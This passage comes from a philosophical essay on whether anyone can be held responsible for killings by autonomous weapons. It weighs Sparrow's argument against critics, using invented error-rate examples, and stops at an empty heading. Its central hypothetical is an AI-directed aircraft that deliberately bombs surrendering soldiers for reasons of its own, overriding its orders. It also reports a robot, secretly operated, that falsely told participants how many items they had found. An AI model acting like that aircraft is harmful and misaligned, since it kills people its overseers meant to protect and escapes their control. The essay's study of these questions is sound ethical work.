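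Matthias moves too quickly from the claim that nobody could predict an event to the claim that nobody is responsible for it. A man who fires a pistol into the air over a crowded square cannot predict whom the bullet will hit, but he is to blame if it kills someone, because he knew the risk. Matthias writes in a note that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best, that is no guarantee against mistakes, and so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But it does help, because a user who knows the error rate knows how much risk he is imposing on other people and can decide not to impose it.

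The claim that society cannot do without learning machines is also less convincing for weapons. A lift has to adapt to changes in use, such as a conference next week, but a missile that flies for fifteen minutes does not need to learn in flight. If engineers let its software keep learning instead of freezing it, that decision is under human control.

### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

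Three years after Matthias, Sparrow applied a similar worry to war in "Killer Robots". He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft did not mistake them for anything else, that its orders were not confused, and that it knew what the bombs would do. It also had reasons for bombing them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten other soldiers, or to avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

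His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander is not responsible for it either.
4. Nor is the weapon.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to fight with truly autonomous weapons.

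Sparrow supports the first premise partly by appeal to respect. If nobody will accept responsibility for killing an enemy, he says, we treat that enemy like vermin. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they can't find anyone responsible for them, and that rules such as discrimination have no force unless they apply to somebody. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war, which is why the word "typically" matters. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

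He considers whether a human operator could approve every attack. He thinks this would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armed forces to give it up because people will be too slow for some kinds of combat and the enemy will attack the radio links.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers, provided they were not negligent. The first is that if the manufacturer has warned buyers that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle regardless take on the responsibility. This reason moves responsibility to somebody else, so it cannot show by itself that nobody is responsible. The second reason, which is more important to him, is that a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for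 what their children do after leaving their care.

Yet in his own example, the programmers look careless. He explains in a note that the aircraft's "reasons" could come from weighing objectives that people had given it, such as preserving friendly forces, attacking enemy morale and finding out how well new bombs work. Engineers who told an aircraft to attack enemy morale, without firmly forbidding it to kill prisoners, should have foreseen that it might kill them. The engineers would be blameless only if they had forbidden it and tested the aircraft thoroughly, and the aircraft had still come to override the prohibition. That could happen, but it is much more unusual than a learning system doing something unexpected.

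Armed forces usually prefer to say that the officer who orders the weapon's use accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Sparrow agrees when a weapon is merely unpredictable. Using one is like using long-range artillery, where the officer remains responsible if a shell lands off target. But he thinks autonomy must involve more than unpredictability, because otherwise weapons would become less reliable as they became more autonomous, and people expect "smart" weapons to be more reliable than ordinary ones. He thinks autonomous weapons differ because they choose their own targets, so an officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. Past some point, he argues, it is unfair to blame the officer for a choice he did not control.

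The puzzle about reliability disappears if "autonomous" means what it does in the Pentagon's directive. A weapon can be autonomous in that sense and still be very predictable, as Horowitz says the Harpy is. An officer who launches such a weapon has not lost control of it in any sense that would excuse him. Sparrow's third premise therefore requires that the weapon also be able to do something other than what its orders and design lead people to expect. The case for excusing the officer depends on this ability, which Sparrow does not explain. He says that the sense in which the weapon "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious", because free will is too large a topic for his article.

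The last candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. Sparrow argues that people can properly praise or blame only what they could also properly reward or punish. He imagines docking a robot's pay, restricting its movements, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the robot's suffering could move people to sympathy and they would feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. If engineers built a machine that could really suffer, it would have a claim on our concern much as a soldier does. Sending it into battle would then defeat the purpose of building it, which was to fight without risking soldiers.

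An army could still insist on blaming the officer. Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to him, while blaming nobody would be unfair to the people the weapon killed.

### Between a mine and a soldier

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to excuse the officer and yet not be responsible itself. A nine-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions about whom to shoot. He doesn't understand enough about what he is doing to deserve punishment, but the officer who ordered him into action doesn't control him either. The officer lacks control even if the child is reliable. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child could still do something else.

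Sparrow describes a range of cases, from things with little or no autonomy, such as mines, to normal adults. Things at the low end can cause deaths, but any responsibility lies with whoever put them there. Between the two ends, in a region with blurred edges, are beings whose actions can no longer be attributed to the people who set them in motion, but who are not developed enough as moral agents to be fully responsible. Sparrow thinks that machines could easily enter this region and that it is hard to imagine them becoming fully responsible. Robillard's dilemma leaves no room for this region, although dogs and toddlers already belong in it.

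It doesn't follow that nobody is responsible for what happens there. Sparrow relies on the principle that others cannot be responsible for an agent's actions in so far as those actions are its own. This would leave a gap if responsibility for a death were a fixed amount, because a half-autonomous machine would take half of it away from people without being able to bear it. But more than one person can be fully responsible for the same death. When a woman hires a killer, both of them are fully to blame for the murder.

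Sparrow admits in a note that the principle is oversimplified, because other people can share responsibility by assisting an agent or creating the circumstances in which it acts. This is a significant concession because the people who arm a weapon, give it its aims and send it to a battlefield do both. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, objects that if the principle were strictly true, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously in war, because soldiers kill for ends that are not strictly their own.

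### Does any weapon of 2026 fit the description?

Sparrow's argument covers far fewer weapons than its title suggests. He writes that fire-and-forget weapons, which find their own path or pursue a target to some limited extent, raise no ethical questions that other modern long-range weapons do not. In a later interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he goes further and compares any robot without consciousness or will to a landmine, even if it has a very sophisticated computer and can track and attack various targets. He says responsibility for the deaths it causes belongs to whoever placed it, ordered its use or designed it. By this standard, his argument gives no reason to treat the Harpy differently from a cruise missile.

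The weapons that do concern Sparrow would have internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values. They would revise these states themselves, learn from experience and act for reasons. He said in the interview that no military robot at the time came anywhere near this.

Nothing publicly known about the weapons of 2026 shows that any of them has goals of its own. Even if the Bumblebee and the Molniya can pick out targets by themselves, they have no motives such as frightening the enemy or taking revenge. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that because such weapons inherit their goals from people, they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. That judgment was about the near future as it looked in 2022, but it still seems right about the weapons that armed forces have publicly described.

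It may not stay right for long. General-purpose AI systems can already plan long tasks and find ways of doing them that nobody listed in advance. An air force that put such a system in charge of a bomber would come closer to Sparrow's example. How close depends on what he requires of the machine. The 2007 article requires states that function as ends, and a machine might soon have those, if none does yet. But if functioning is all that matters, it is hard to see why the machine's choice should excuse the officer, since a chess program's "wanting" to get its queen out does not excuse a player who uses it to cheat. In the interview, the requirement seems to be consciousness and will. If a machine had both, its choice might well excuse the officer, but nobody has shown how to build such a machine, or how to tell whether someone had.

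### Responsible for which deaths?

Sparrow says that someone must be responsible for "each death caused in war", while Schieman takes the requirement to be about unjustified killing. The argument has different weaknesses under each reading.

If "responsible" means open to blame, the requirement cannot apply to every death, because in the traditional view nobody is to blame for killing an enemy rifleman in a fair fight. Sparrow's remarks about relatives suggest that he has a milder and reasonable requirement in mind, that somebody should be able to say who ordered the killing and why. But an officer could do this without having controlled the aircraft's choice, by saying that he sent it, what he sent it to do, and what he knew about it at the time. When Sparrow rules out the officer, however, he is asking whom it would be fair to punish. His first premise is most plausible if "responsible"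 means having to answer for a death, and his third if it means open to punishment, but the argument is valid only if both premises use the word in the same sense.

Sparrow could reply, correctly, that an officer who explains why he sent the aircraft has not explained why it bombed men who were surrendering. But a gunner whose shell falls short can't say much about why it killed those particular villagers either, and Sparrow agrees that the officer who ordered the gunner to fire remains responsible for the firing.

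If the requirement is only about wrongful deaths, "responsible" can mean blameworthy throughout the argument. But then the argument needs a reason why every wrongful death, or nearly every one, must have a culprit. The philosophers Simpson and Müller think it need not have one. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley's article in The Gradient, explains that they compare autonomous weapons with other products of engineering. If engineers were right to build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, nobody is to blame when heavy traffic and the worst rain in 1,000 years bring it down. They would permit an autonomous weapon if it endangered non-combatants less than an all-human army would, and if the risk were as low as technology allowed.

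Cogley objects that the weapons they discuss, such as one that attacks only pickup trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back, are not autonomous enough to raise Sparrow's problem. He also points out that if an army trained its soldiers better and one still committed a war crime, people would rightly ask whether he deserved punishment, however low the overall risk had become. This is a good point about soldiers, but people ask the question because a soldier, unlike a bridge, might deserve punishment. So the second objection works only against weapons that are more like soldiers than like bridges, and Cogley himself says that the risk framework is good enough for current weapons and those likely in the near future.

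Sparrow's word "typically" also causes a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers in a campaign would wrongly kill 40 people, 25 by murder and 15 in blameless accidents, while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 10, with nobody to blame for any of them. The soldiers would cause more deaths for which nobody is to blame, 15 against 10, but the weapons would fail the test because it is typically impossible to find a culprit when they kill wrongly. Sparrow can't mean that the proportion is what counts, because an army whose only wrongful killings were the 15 accidents would then fail too, and would pass if it also murdered 25 prisoners.

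A better version of the argument would be that autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, are not the sort of beings who could be responsible if they did wrong. This avoids the absurd result, but the objection is then to what is doing the killing, so it depends on the disputed claims about respect rather than on a need to find someone to blame.

### A weapon that never errs

Cogley credits Purves and colleagues with the point that nobody would have to worry about robots' mistakes if robots never made any. Suppose engineers built an aircraft that always recognised surrender and never killed anyone unlawfully. If Sparrow's requirement is about wrongful deaths, this aircraft could not violate it, because it would cause none.

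If the requirement is about every death, the officer would now be harder to excuse, though the argument might seem to survive because the aircraft would still choose which enemies to kill. If he knew that the aircraft would attack only enemy troops in his sector, he would know more about the results of his order than almost any gunner does. Sparrow's example of the child assassin suggests he might answer that an agent may be reliable even if nobody controls it. But someone who sends a reliable assassin to kill a man is responsible for the death if the assassin succeeds.

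Anyone who would object even to the flawless aircraft therefore needs another argument, perhaps one of those about what soldiers owe their enemies. No real weapon is flawless, so the argument that nobody is responsible could still apply to any of them.

### Blame without suffering

In another note, Sparrow allows that punishment may not have to make an offender suffer if its purpose is to educate or reform him. Cogley develops this possibility by imagining a future weapon with what he calls "machine guilt". The weapon could register that an act was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and as a result would change how it rates similar acts. He thinks guilt corrects people's mistakes in much the same way, although in people it also hurts. After bombing the prisoners, an aircraft with machine guilt could take in the criticism, acknowledge the fault and report that it had changed.

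Cogley holds that such an aircraft would deserve blame, at least within the field it was built for. Disabling or destroying it in a way that expressed condemnation could teach other robots and perhaps restore some trust. He admits that this might not strictly be punishment, because punishment has to harm someone. Since the aircraft would feel no pain, sending it into battle would not raise Sparrow's worry about creating new victims.

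Much depends on what counts as acknowledging a fault. An email filter changes when its user marks a message as junk, but nobody thinks it has accepted blame. Cogley's aircraft would do more than the filter, because it would represent its act as wrong and say so. But he adds that engineers might design it to correct itself as soon as someone told it about the mistake, without punishment. That seems right, and it makes the process look a lot like repair. Repairing a faulty brake so that it won't fail again doesn't imply that the brake was responsible for the crash.

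The aircraft still seems to lack something, because it would not care about what it had done. Cogley says that human guilt involves caring but machine guilt need not, and he is interested only in whether machine guilt serves the same function. Sparrow insists that a responsible agent must be able to suffer, but someone can disagree with Cogley without requiring this. They can say that a responsible agent must be able to see a prisoner's life as a reason not to kill him, and that an aircraft doesn't gain this ability merely because criticism has changed some numbers inside it.

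People seem ready to blame robots. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where people had to find seven items. However many they found, Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards 65 per cent held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly operating Robovie, and 71 per cent of the participants believed that it was acting by itself. Many of them must therefore have blamed the robot for what its operators did. The experiment is poor evidence that robots deserve blame, but it suggests that an army might find it easy to blame a robot for what an officer did.

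*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots cannot be responsible, whether or not they can feel pain, because products of engineering cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. If so, even machine guilt that worked well would not make a weapon responsible. But this would also weaken Sparrow's case for excusing people. If a weapon's choices are never truly its own, it is less clear why the people who built it and sent it out should stop being responsible for them.

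### A gap or a guilty recruiter?

The child soldier is Sparrow's only real example of a gap, and the adult who armed the child is an obvious culprit. In the interview, Sparrow says that the person who conscripts children seems to be responsible for conscripting them rather than for what they do in battle. He adds that it would be unfair to blame their commanding officer if he had orders to send them.

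This is hard to accept for most of what child soldiers do. A recruiter who arms nine-year-olds for an attack on a village knows that they are likely to kill villagers, and that danger is one reason he should not have recruited them. If a man hands a loaded pistol to a toddler at a party and the toddler shoots a guest, people blame the man for the guest's death as well as for handing over the pistol. The officer who received the children under orders has a better excuse than the recruiter, though he might still have kept them away from the village.

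Sparrow's answer is more plausible for acts that have little to do with what made recruiting the boys so dangerous. Suppose one of the boys poisons another over a game of cards. The recruiter is to blame for the boy being in the army, but less obviously for the poisoning.

The case of the guilty recruiter does not settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He is easy to hold responsible because he had done something terrible before anyone fired a shot. An officer who sends out an untested weapon, or sends a good one to a place it is not fit for, resembles him closely enough to deserve similar blame. But an officer might instead choose a well-tested weapon, use it where the tests apply, and find that it has killed prisoners for a reason no test had revealed. He is more like the commander of an adult soldier who commits a murder nobody could have foreseen, where the blame falls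 on the murderer. If the weapon really made a choice of its own, in Sparrow's strong sense, nobody corresponds to the murderer, and there may be a true gap in responsibility. If it did not, as seems true of every weapon publicly known to be in use in 2026, the deaths were an accident or somebody was negligent after all.

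## Whether the commander can fairly be held responsible

Armies have long held commanders responsible. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) quotes a US Army regulation under which "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". This rule establishes whom the army will hold to account, but it doesn't show that doing so is fair to the commander. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame an officer for a choice he did not control. Whether Sparrow is right depends a good deal on what the officer knew about the weapon when he launched it.

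### Forty vehicles

In this invented example, an area holds 40 vehicles. Three are enemy rocket launchers, which are valid targets, and the other 37 are farm lorries, buses and cars. A commander orders a weapon to search the area and attack every launcher it finds. In tests, the weapon recognised 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other vehicles. On average it will flag 2.85 launchers (3 × 0.95) and 0.74 other vehicles (37 × 0.02), so about one in five of the vehicles it flags (0.74 of 3.59) will be a mistake.

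As in the earlier example of tanks near a motorway, the share of attacks that go wrong is much higher than the 2 per cent error rate a manufacturer could truthfully advertise. If the weapon's mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one wrong vehicle is 1 − 0.98³⁷, or about 53 per cent.

A commander who knows all this can't say he was surprised that the weapon destroyed a bus. He did not know which vehicle it would attack by mistake, but he knew that each of the 37 drivers had a 1 in 50 chance of being the victim. Most people would expect a pilot who was only 80 per cent sure that a vehicle was a launcher to look again before firing. By sending this weapon, the commander accepts roughly that level of certainty for every attack it makes. He might have a good defence if the launchers were about to fire on a city and nothing else could reach them in time.

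He also chose where the weapon would search. If scouts have told him that all three launchers are in one corner of the area, with only seven other vehicles, he could confine the search to that corner. The expected number of mistakes would fall from 0.74 to 0.14, and about one attack in 21 would be wrong. If he ignores the scouts and searches the whole area, he is to blame for the extra risk, even though he did not pick out any of the vehicles himself.

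### Control over a risk

Himmelreich explains why this commander has enough control to be responsible. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and even uses a demanding definition of it. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order he can give such that:

1. if he gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
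2. if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An order that merely makes the outcome more likely does not meet the definition of control. But the definition gives only a sufficient condition, so a commander who doesn't meet it might still have control in some weaker sense.

If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain hour, the weapon will bomb it, and if he doesn't, the compound will be safe, assuming nobody else has orders to bomb it. He therefore controls whether the compound is destroyed, however much the weapon does by itself. But suppose he orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it attacks a particular vehicle. In many similar situations it would have attacked another vehicle, or none, so he did not control whether it attacked that one. Himmelreich thinks the commander still controlled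 a more general, "probabilistic" outcome, which is that the weapon was out on patrol and attacked either some target or no target.

Described like that, the outcome is close to trivial. A weapon on patrol will attack either something or nothing, so controlling this outcome just means controlling whether to launch the weapon, and nobody denied that the commander could do that. The account is more informative if the outcome includes the odds. In the invented example, the commander has complete control over the risk this weapon poses to the 37 drivers, which is 1 in 50 if he gives the order and zero if he doesn't.

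If he orders ten such missions in ten similar areas, the weapon will wrongly attack about seven vehicles on average, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is above 99.9 per cent. In nearly every such case, civilians will die if he gives the orders and will not if he doesn't. So he controls whether the weapon kills civilians, not just the risk that it will, although he still doesn't control which ones.

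Hoping for a better outcome does not excuse a commander. Himmelreich imagines a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber on a mission that everyone knows is dangerous. The climber and a ranger both die. The commander can be asked to explain the decision and may owe the families an apology, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich mainly shows that a commander is answerable in this way. He leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy, so he has not fully met Sparrow's challenge, which was about whom it would be fair to punish.

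Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs soldiers it has correctly identified as surrendering, is a harder case than a weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher. Himmelreich replies that the commander takes this risk too, that anyone can foresee that a weapon might go wrong, and that people should have to foresee more when more is at stake. This is reasonable, but almost anything might go wrong. A woman who lends her brother a car knows that he might kill someone with it, but if he was a careful driver, nobody blames her when he does. Himmelreich asks how improbable an outcome can be and still count as within the commander's control, but he does not answer.

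### From the risk to the death

The family of a driver whom the weapon killed will want to hear about him, and will not be much interested in probabilistic outcomes. Himmelreich sets out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander did not control whether the weapon attacked this vehicle.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
3. The commander is responsible for the attack on this vehicle.

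Himmelreich rejects the third. He describes a killer who has two people at his mercy and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies but not which. Himmelreich thinks people can condemn the killer as harshly as they like while accepting that, strictly speaking, his responsibility is based on the death of one or the other.

The commander exposed all 37 drivers to the same risk. If he is responsible only for that risk, he owes the dead man's family no more than he owes the 36 drivers who got home. This is an awkward result, because surely he owes the family a kind of explanation that he doesn't owe the others. Himmelreich himself quotes the legal philosopher Duff as saying that we must answer for harms we cause by accident, a remark about harms rather than risks.

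It seems better to reject the second claim, at least in its strict form. A drunk driver who passes out at the wheel has no control over his car when it kills a cyclist, but he did control whether to drink before driving. Philosophers who hold a tracing theory say he is responsible for the death because it traces back to that earlier choice. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for a particular death because it resulted from a risk he controlled and was the kind of death that made the risk worth worrying about.

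A commander who has to answer for a death is not necessarily to blame for it. Two commanders might give the same order on the same information, and both weapons destroy three launchers, but the second also destroys a bus full of people. Only the second commander has to answer for the passengers, but it is hard to believe that he made a worse decision than the first. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he had good enough reasons to impose the risk, so we can judge it by his responsibility for the risk alone. That responsibility does not explain why he has to answer to the families of those particular passengers.

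### How much risk is fair?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the most important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They use the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have, given what it costs, what good it does, and who will suffer if it fails. A system may fall short of this moral standard.

The tolerance level determines who is to blame for a failure. Nobody was to blame for the bridge that fell in the worst rain in 1,000 years, but an engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete, or a driver who takes a 7-ton lorry over a bridge marked for 5 tons, is to blame if the bridge collapses. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is within its tolerance level. If a malaria drug should make no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, only its record with many patients can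 show whether it exceeds that rate.

Simpson and Müller think public authorities should set the standard for autonomous weapons, engineers should build to it, and commanders should use the weapons only in the conditions it assumes. A commander who goes beyond those conditions is to blame for the wrongful deaths that follow. Even if everyone does their part, there may be some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Their example is a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They do not deny that the non-combatant had a right not to be killed, but they think it can be permissible to act in a way that leads to such a death.

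Simpson and Müller require that the weapon endanger civilians less than an all-human force would and that the risk be as low as technology allows. An obvious objection is that an army with such weapons keeps its own soldiers safe and leaves the risk with foreign civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing the weapons to a dam built above a village that used to flood. The villagers now face the danger that the dam will collapse, but they are better off if this is less likely to drown them than the floods were. It would be better if everyone's risk fell equally, but Simpson and Müller think civilians could reasonably accept a smaller risk even if the soldiers attacking them faced none.

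These conditions are stricter than they look when applied to the 40 vehicles. The weapon, which would wrongly attack 0.74 vehicles on average, fails the first condition if helicopter crews hunting the same launchers would wrongly attack 0.3, but passes if they would wrongly attack 1.2. Suppose, in the second case, that the weapon could send an operator a picture of each vehicle it flags, and that the operator would catch four mistakes out of five. The expected number of wrong attacks would then fall to about 0.15. A commander who had a working radio link but did not use it would be imposing an unfair risk, even though his weapon was safer than the helicopters. A theory meant to show that autonomous weapons are permissible would therefore often require a person to check their targets.

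The comparison with soldiers also assumes that soldiers would otherwise have been sent. Without the weapon, a commander might have left the launchers alone because he thought the area too dangerous for helicopters. In that case, the weapon raises the drivers' risk of being attacked by his side from zero to 1 in 50. Simpson and Müller concede that weapons that spare one's own soldiers may make it too easy to go to war, but they treat this as a separate objection. It also affects their first condition whenever a commander orders an attack that he would not have asked soldiers to make.

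### If the figures are missing or wrong

If nobody has measured the weapon's error rates, the commander can't excuse himself by saying he had no idea it would attack buses, because he had no reason to think it wouldn't. According to an essay published by Oxford's Uehiro Centre, a responsibility gap is most plausible when people use a weapon without knowing that it could commit a war crime. But a commander may know that a weapon can attack the wrong people without knowing how often it will. He would be gambling with other people's lives by using it, and he should usually wait for tests.

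Blame is harder to assign if the figures exist but do not hold where he uses the weapon. Suppose the tests took place in a desert and he sends the weapon over snow-covered farmland, where it still recognises 95 per cent of launchers but wrongly flags 10 per cent of other vehicles. It will now flag about 6.6 vehicles on average, of which 3.7, or more than half, are mistakes. If the manual warned him that the tests covered only deserts, he is to blame. If the manufacturer falsely claimed to have tested the weapon in snow, and he had no reason to doubt it, the manufacturer bears most of the blame.

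It is also possible that everyone was careful. The tests covered snowy farmland, but the farmers in this district have just bought a new kind of trailer that the software classifies as a launcher, and nobody in the army could have known. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, calls this a hard case, because the weapon does harm although nobody was careless or intended it. In her easy cases, someone deliberately uses the weapon to commit a crime.

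A commander can't use this excuse for long. If the weapon wrongly attacks four vehicles on its first mission, he should suspect that something has changed. At the advertised error rate of 2 per cent, four or more mistakes would occur in only about one mission in 160, but at 10 per cent they would occur in about half. To notice the mistakes, he needs to find out what the weapon attacked. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects this to be easier than with soldiers, because the weapon can record what it did and what instructions it had. If the commander launches it again the next morning without looking at the records, he is to blame for what it does.

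### A subordinate that commits no crime

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. He must have known, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and he must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. Lawyers call this command responsibility.

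Command responsibility does not fit an autonomous weapon very well. It makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime, and a war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher has no such state of mind, so there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be liable. He also cannot punish the weapon as he could a subordinate.

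The commander may still be guilty of a crime of his own, since he is the one who attacked. If he sent the weapon to kill bus passengers, a court could treat it like any other weapon. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for a person's own crimes, and he may only have been careless. Oddly, a commander who carelessly fails to check whether his weapon will attack buses probably can't be guilty of a war crime, at least under that treaty, although he can be if he carelessly fails to notice that his soldiers are murdering bus passengers. National military law might punish him for neglecting his duty to check the weapon. This gap in international criminal law does not reflect a gap in moral responsibility, because he is at least as much to blame for the weapon's attack as he would be for the soldiers'.

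The moral idea behind command responsibility fits autonomous weapons better than the law does. An officer has to prevent wrongdoing by his soldiers because he has power over them, and in some ways he has more power over a weapon. An army can test a weapon on thousands of scenes before using it, confine it to a small area, and ground it after a mistake. Grounding the weapon and reporting the fault would correspond to the commander's duty to punish offenders, since both are meant to prevent a repeat.

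Oimann notes that responsibility passes up a chain of command even though subordinates have some freedom in carrying out their orders. But command responsibility does not make an officer liable for everything his soldiers do. An officer is not guilty if a well-trained soldier with a clean record murders a prisoner, provided the officer had no warning and responds promptly. Command responsibility therefore supports blaming the commander who ignored four wrongly destroyed vehicles, but not the one whose weapon encountered the new trailer for the first time.

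### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, offer a way to hold someone responsible even in that case. They agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in war, and that neither the programmers nor the robot can be. They propose that a sufficiently senior person, such as a general or a president, should agree beforehand to accept the blame for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The agreement would be a condition of holding the office, in exchange for its prestige. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using such robots, and say that no one should deploy them unless someone accepts this responsibility.

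The person who signs needs no other causal link to what the robots do. According to Champagne and Tonkens, people can connect two things just by agreeing to, as they connect the word "chair" with chairs. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, but a scapegoat has no choice, and they think informed consent makes the arrangement fair.

One clear advantage of the proposal is that it gives a general a strong reason to ask about the error rate, since she will be blamed for every wrecked bus. If she learns that one attack in five will be wrong, she may well refuse to sign.

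It is much less clear that signing can make her blameworthy. People can take on some kinds of responsibility by agreement. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend disappears, and a general could likewise promise to explain every death, see that the families receive compensation, and resign if too many people died. But the friend's disappearance does not make the guarantor dishonest. Suppose a mother signs a paper accepting the blame for whatever her adult son does, and he kills a man in a fight. She might have no right to complain if held to her promise, but she would not have become a killer, and her son would be no less guilty.

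Champagne and Tonkens foresee this objection and reply that it assumes blame requires some real connection with the act. They suggest that people may do well to drop this assumption for automated warfare, but their main reason for dropping it is that this would fill the gap. They also say that the signer should receive the praise when the robots behave well, which they admit is less intuitive. If a robot unexpectedly spared a wounded enemy, it would be absurd to praise a general in another country for her mercy.

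Oimann and Tollon argue that much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps repeats an older dispute about what responsibility is based on. Some philosophers think people are responsible because of facts about them, and that blame is right when it fits those facts. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think responsibility depends on the practice of holding one another responsible, with its resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Champagne and Tonkens need something like the second view, on which a new practice might create a new kind of responsibility. But even in Strawson's account, people resent someone for the ill will or indifference his conduct shows, and a signature alone doesn't show either.

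Signing could itself be wrong. A general who signs without asking for the test results shows indifference, and she is to blame for allowing a risk she did not try to understand. She would be to blame even if the army had never asked her to sign. The signature is still useful because it stops her from claiming later that nobody had told her about the weapon.

### Living with a gap

The farmer with the new trailer may therefore be dead without anyone being to blame. Whether such gaps in responsibility exist is still disputed, and Oimann (2025) took up the question again in *The Morality of the Use of LAWS*, a talk for Belgium's Royal Military Academy. But several philosophers think that a gap would not make the weapon wrong to use.

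Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when they occur. There is no gap if someone was negligent, reckless or malicious, because that person is to blame however autonomous the machine was. This also answers the worry that gaps would encourage carelessness, since a careless commander would still face blame, punishment and demands for compensation, even though careful commanders escape them.

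Königs also denies that a responsibility gap would break the rules of *jus in bello*. Whether an attack is discriminate and proportionate, and whether it uses the least harmful means available, depends on what happens to whom, not on whether anyone can be blamed afterwards. Sparrow can add a rule that someone must be responsible for each death, but that rule needs a defense, and he bases his on respect for the enemy. Königs answers that governments can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to those killed, and that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect.

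His argument about carelessness is sound in principle, but it may work less well in practice because it assumes that people can tell a careful commander from a careless one. If nobody understands why the software attacked the trailer, a careless officer and a careless manufacturer will both say that the accident was unforeseeable, and an investigator may be unable to prove otherwise. Müller's records would help, since they might show that the commander sent the weapon over terrain it had never been tested on. But as Oimann points out, tracing causes does not settle who is morally responsible, and no recording could show whether the commander ought to have doubted the manual.

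The monuments are not a very good answer either. A monument might honour the farmer, but his family would not learn from it why he died. The commander could tell them, just as the leader of the failed rescue could speak to the ranger's parents. Even if nobody is to blame for the farmer's death, someone can still have to explain it, and that would give the relatives much of what Sparrow wanted for them.

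Müller accepts that frequent or systematic responsibility gaps would rule out a weapon, but he does not think that rare gaps justify a ban. He expects autonomous weapons to reduce the number of gaps, because it is already impossible to establish who was responsible for many wartime killings. Oimann reports a similar argument by Patrick Taylor Smith, who says that human soldiers also do things that their commanders neither ordered nor could have anticipated. But the soldier himself is usually to blame in such cases, which weakens the comparison.

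The number of responsibility gaps is also a poor measure of a weapon, as the example of the army that murdered 25 prisoners suggested. The seven or so wrongful attacks in the ten missions may involve no gap, because a commander who knew the figures chose to accept them. A far more accurate weapon that made one unforeseeable mistake in ten missions could leave a gap, but it would plainly be the better one to use.

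Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further, arguing that such gaps are sometimes welcome. He writes about autonomous machines in general and about tragic choices, in which something important is lost whatever one does. People may persuade themselves that such a choice was not tragic, leave it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Danaher thinks that machines could let people delegate tragic choices with fewer drawbacks, but only if they accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell, who had argued for closing the accountability gaps that autonomous weapons leave, welcomed the challenge but noted that Danaher deals more with moral responsibility than with legal liability. So even if Danaher is right, the victims might still be owed compensation.

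His argument would fit a case in war where two missiles are coming in, one towards a school and the other towards a hospital, and a defensive battery has a single interceptor left. Leaving the choice to a machine might spare a young officer years of guilt without obviously wronging anyone. But the commander who sends a weapon to search among 40 vehicles has time to study the error rate, narrow the search or call off the attack, and he is more likely to do these things if he expects to be held responsible for the deaths.

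## Responsibility in a chain of people and programs

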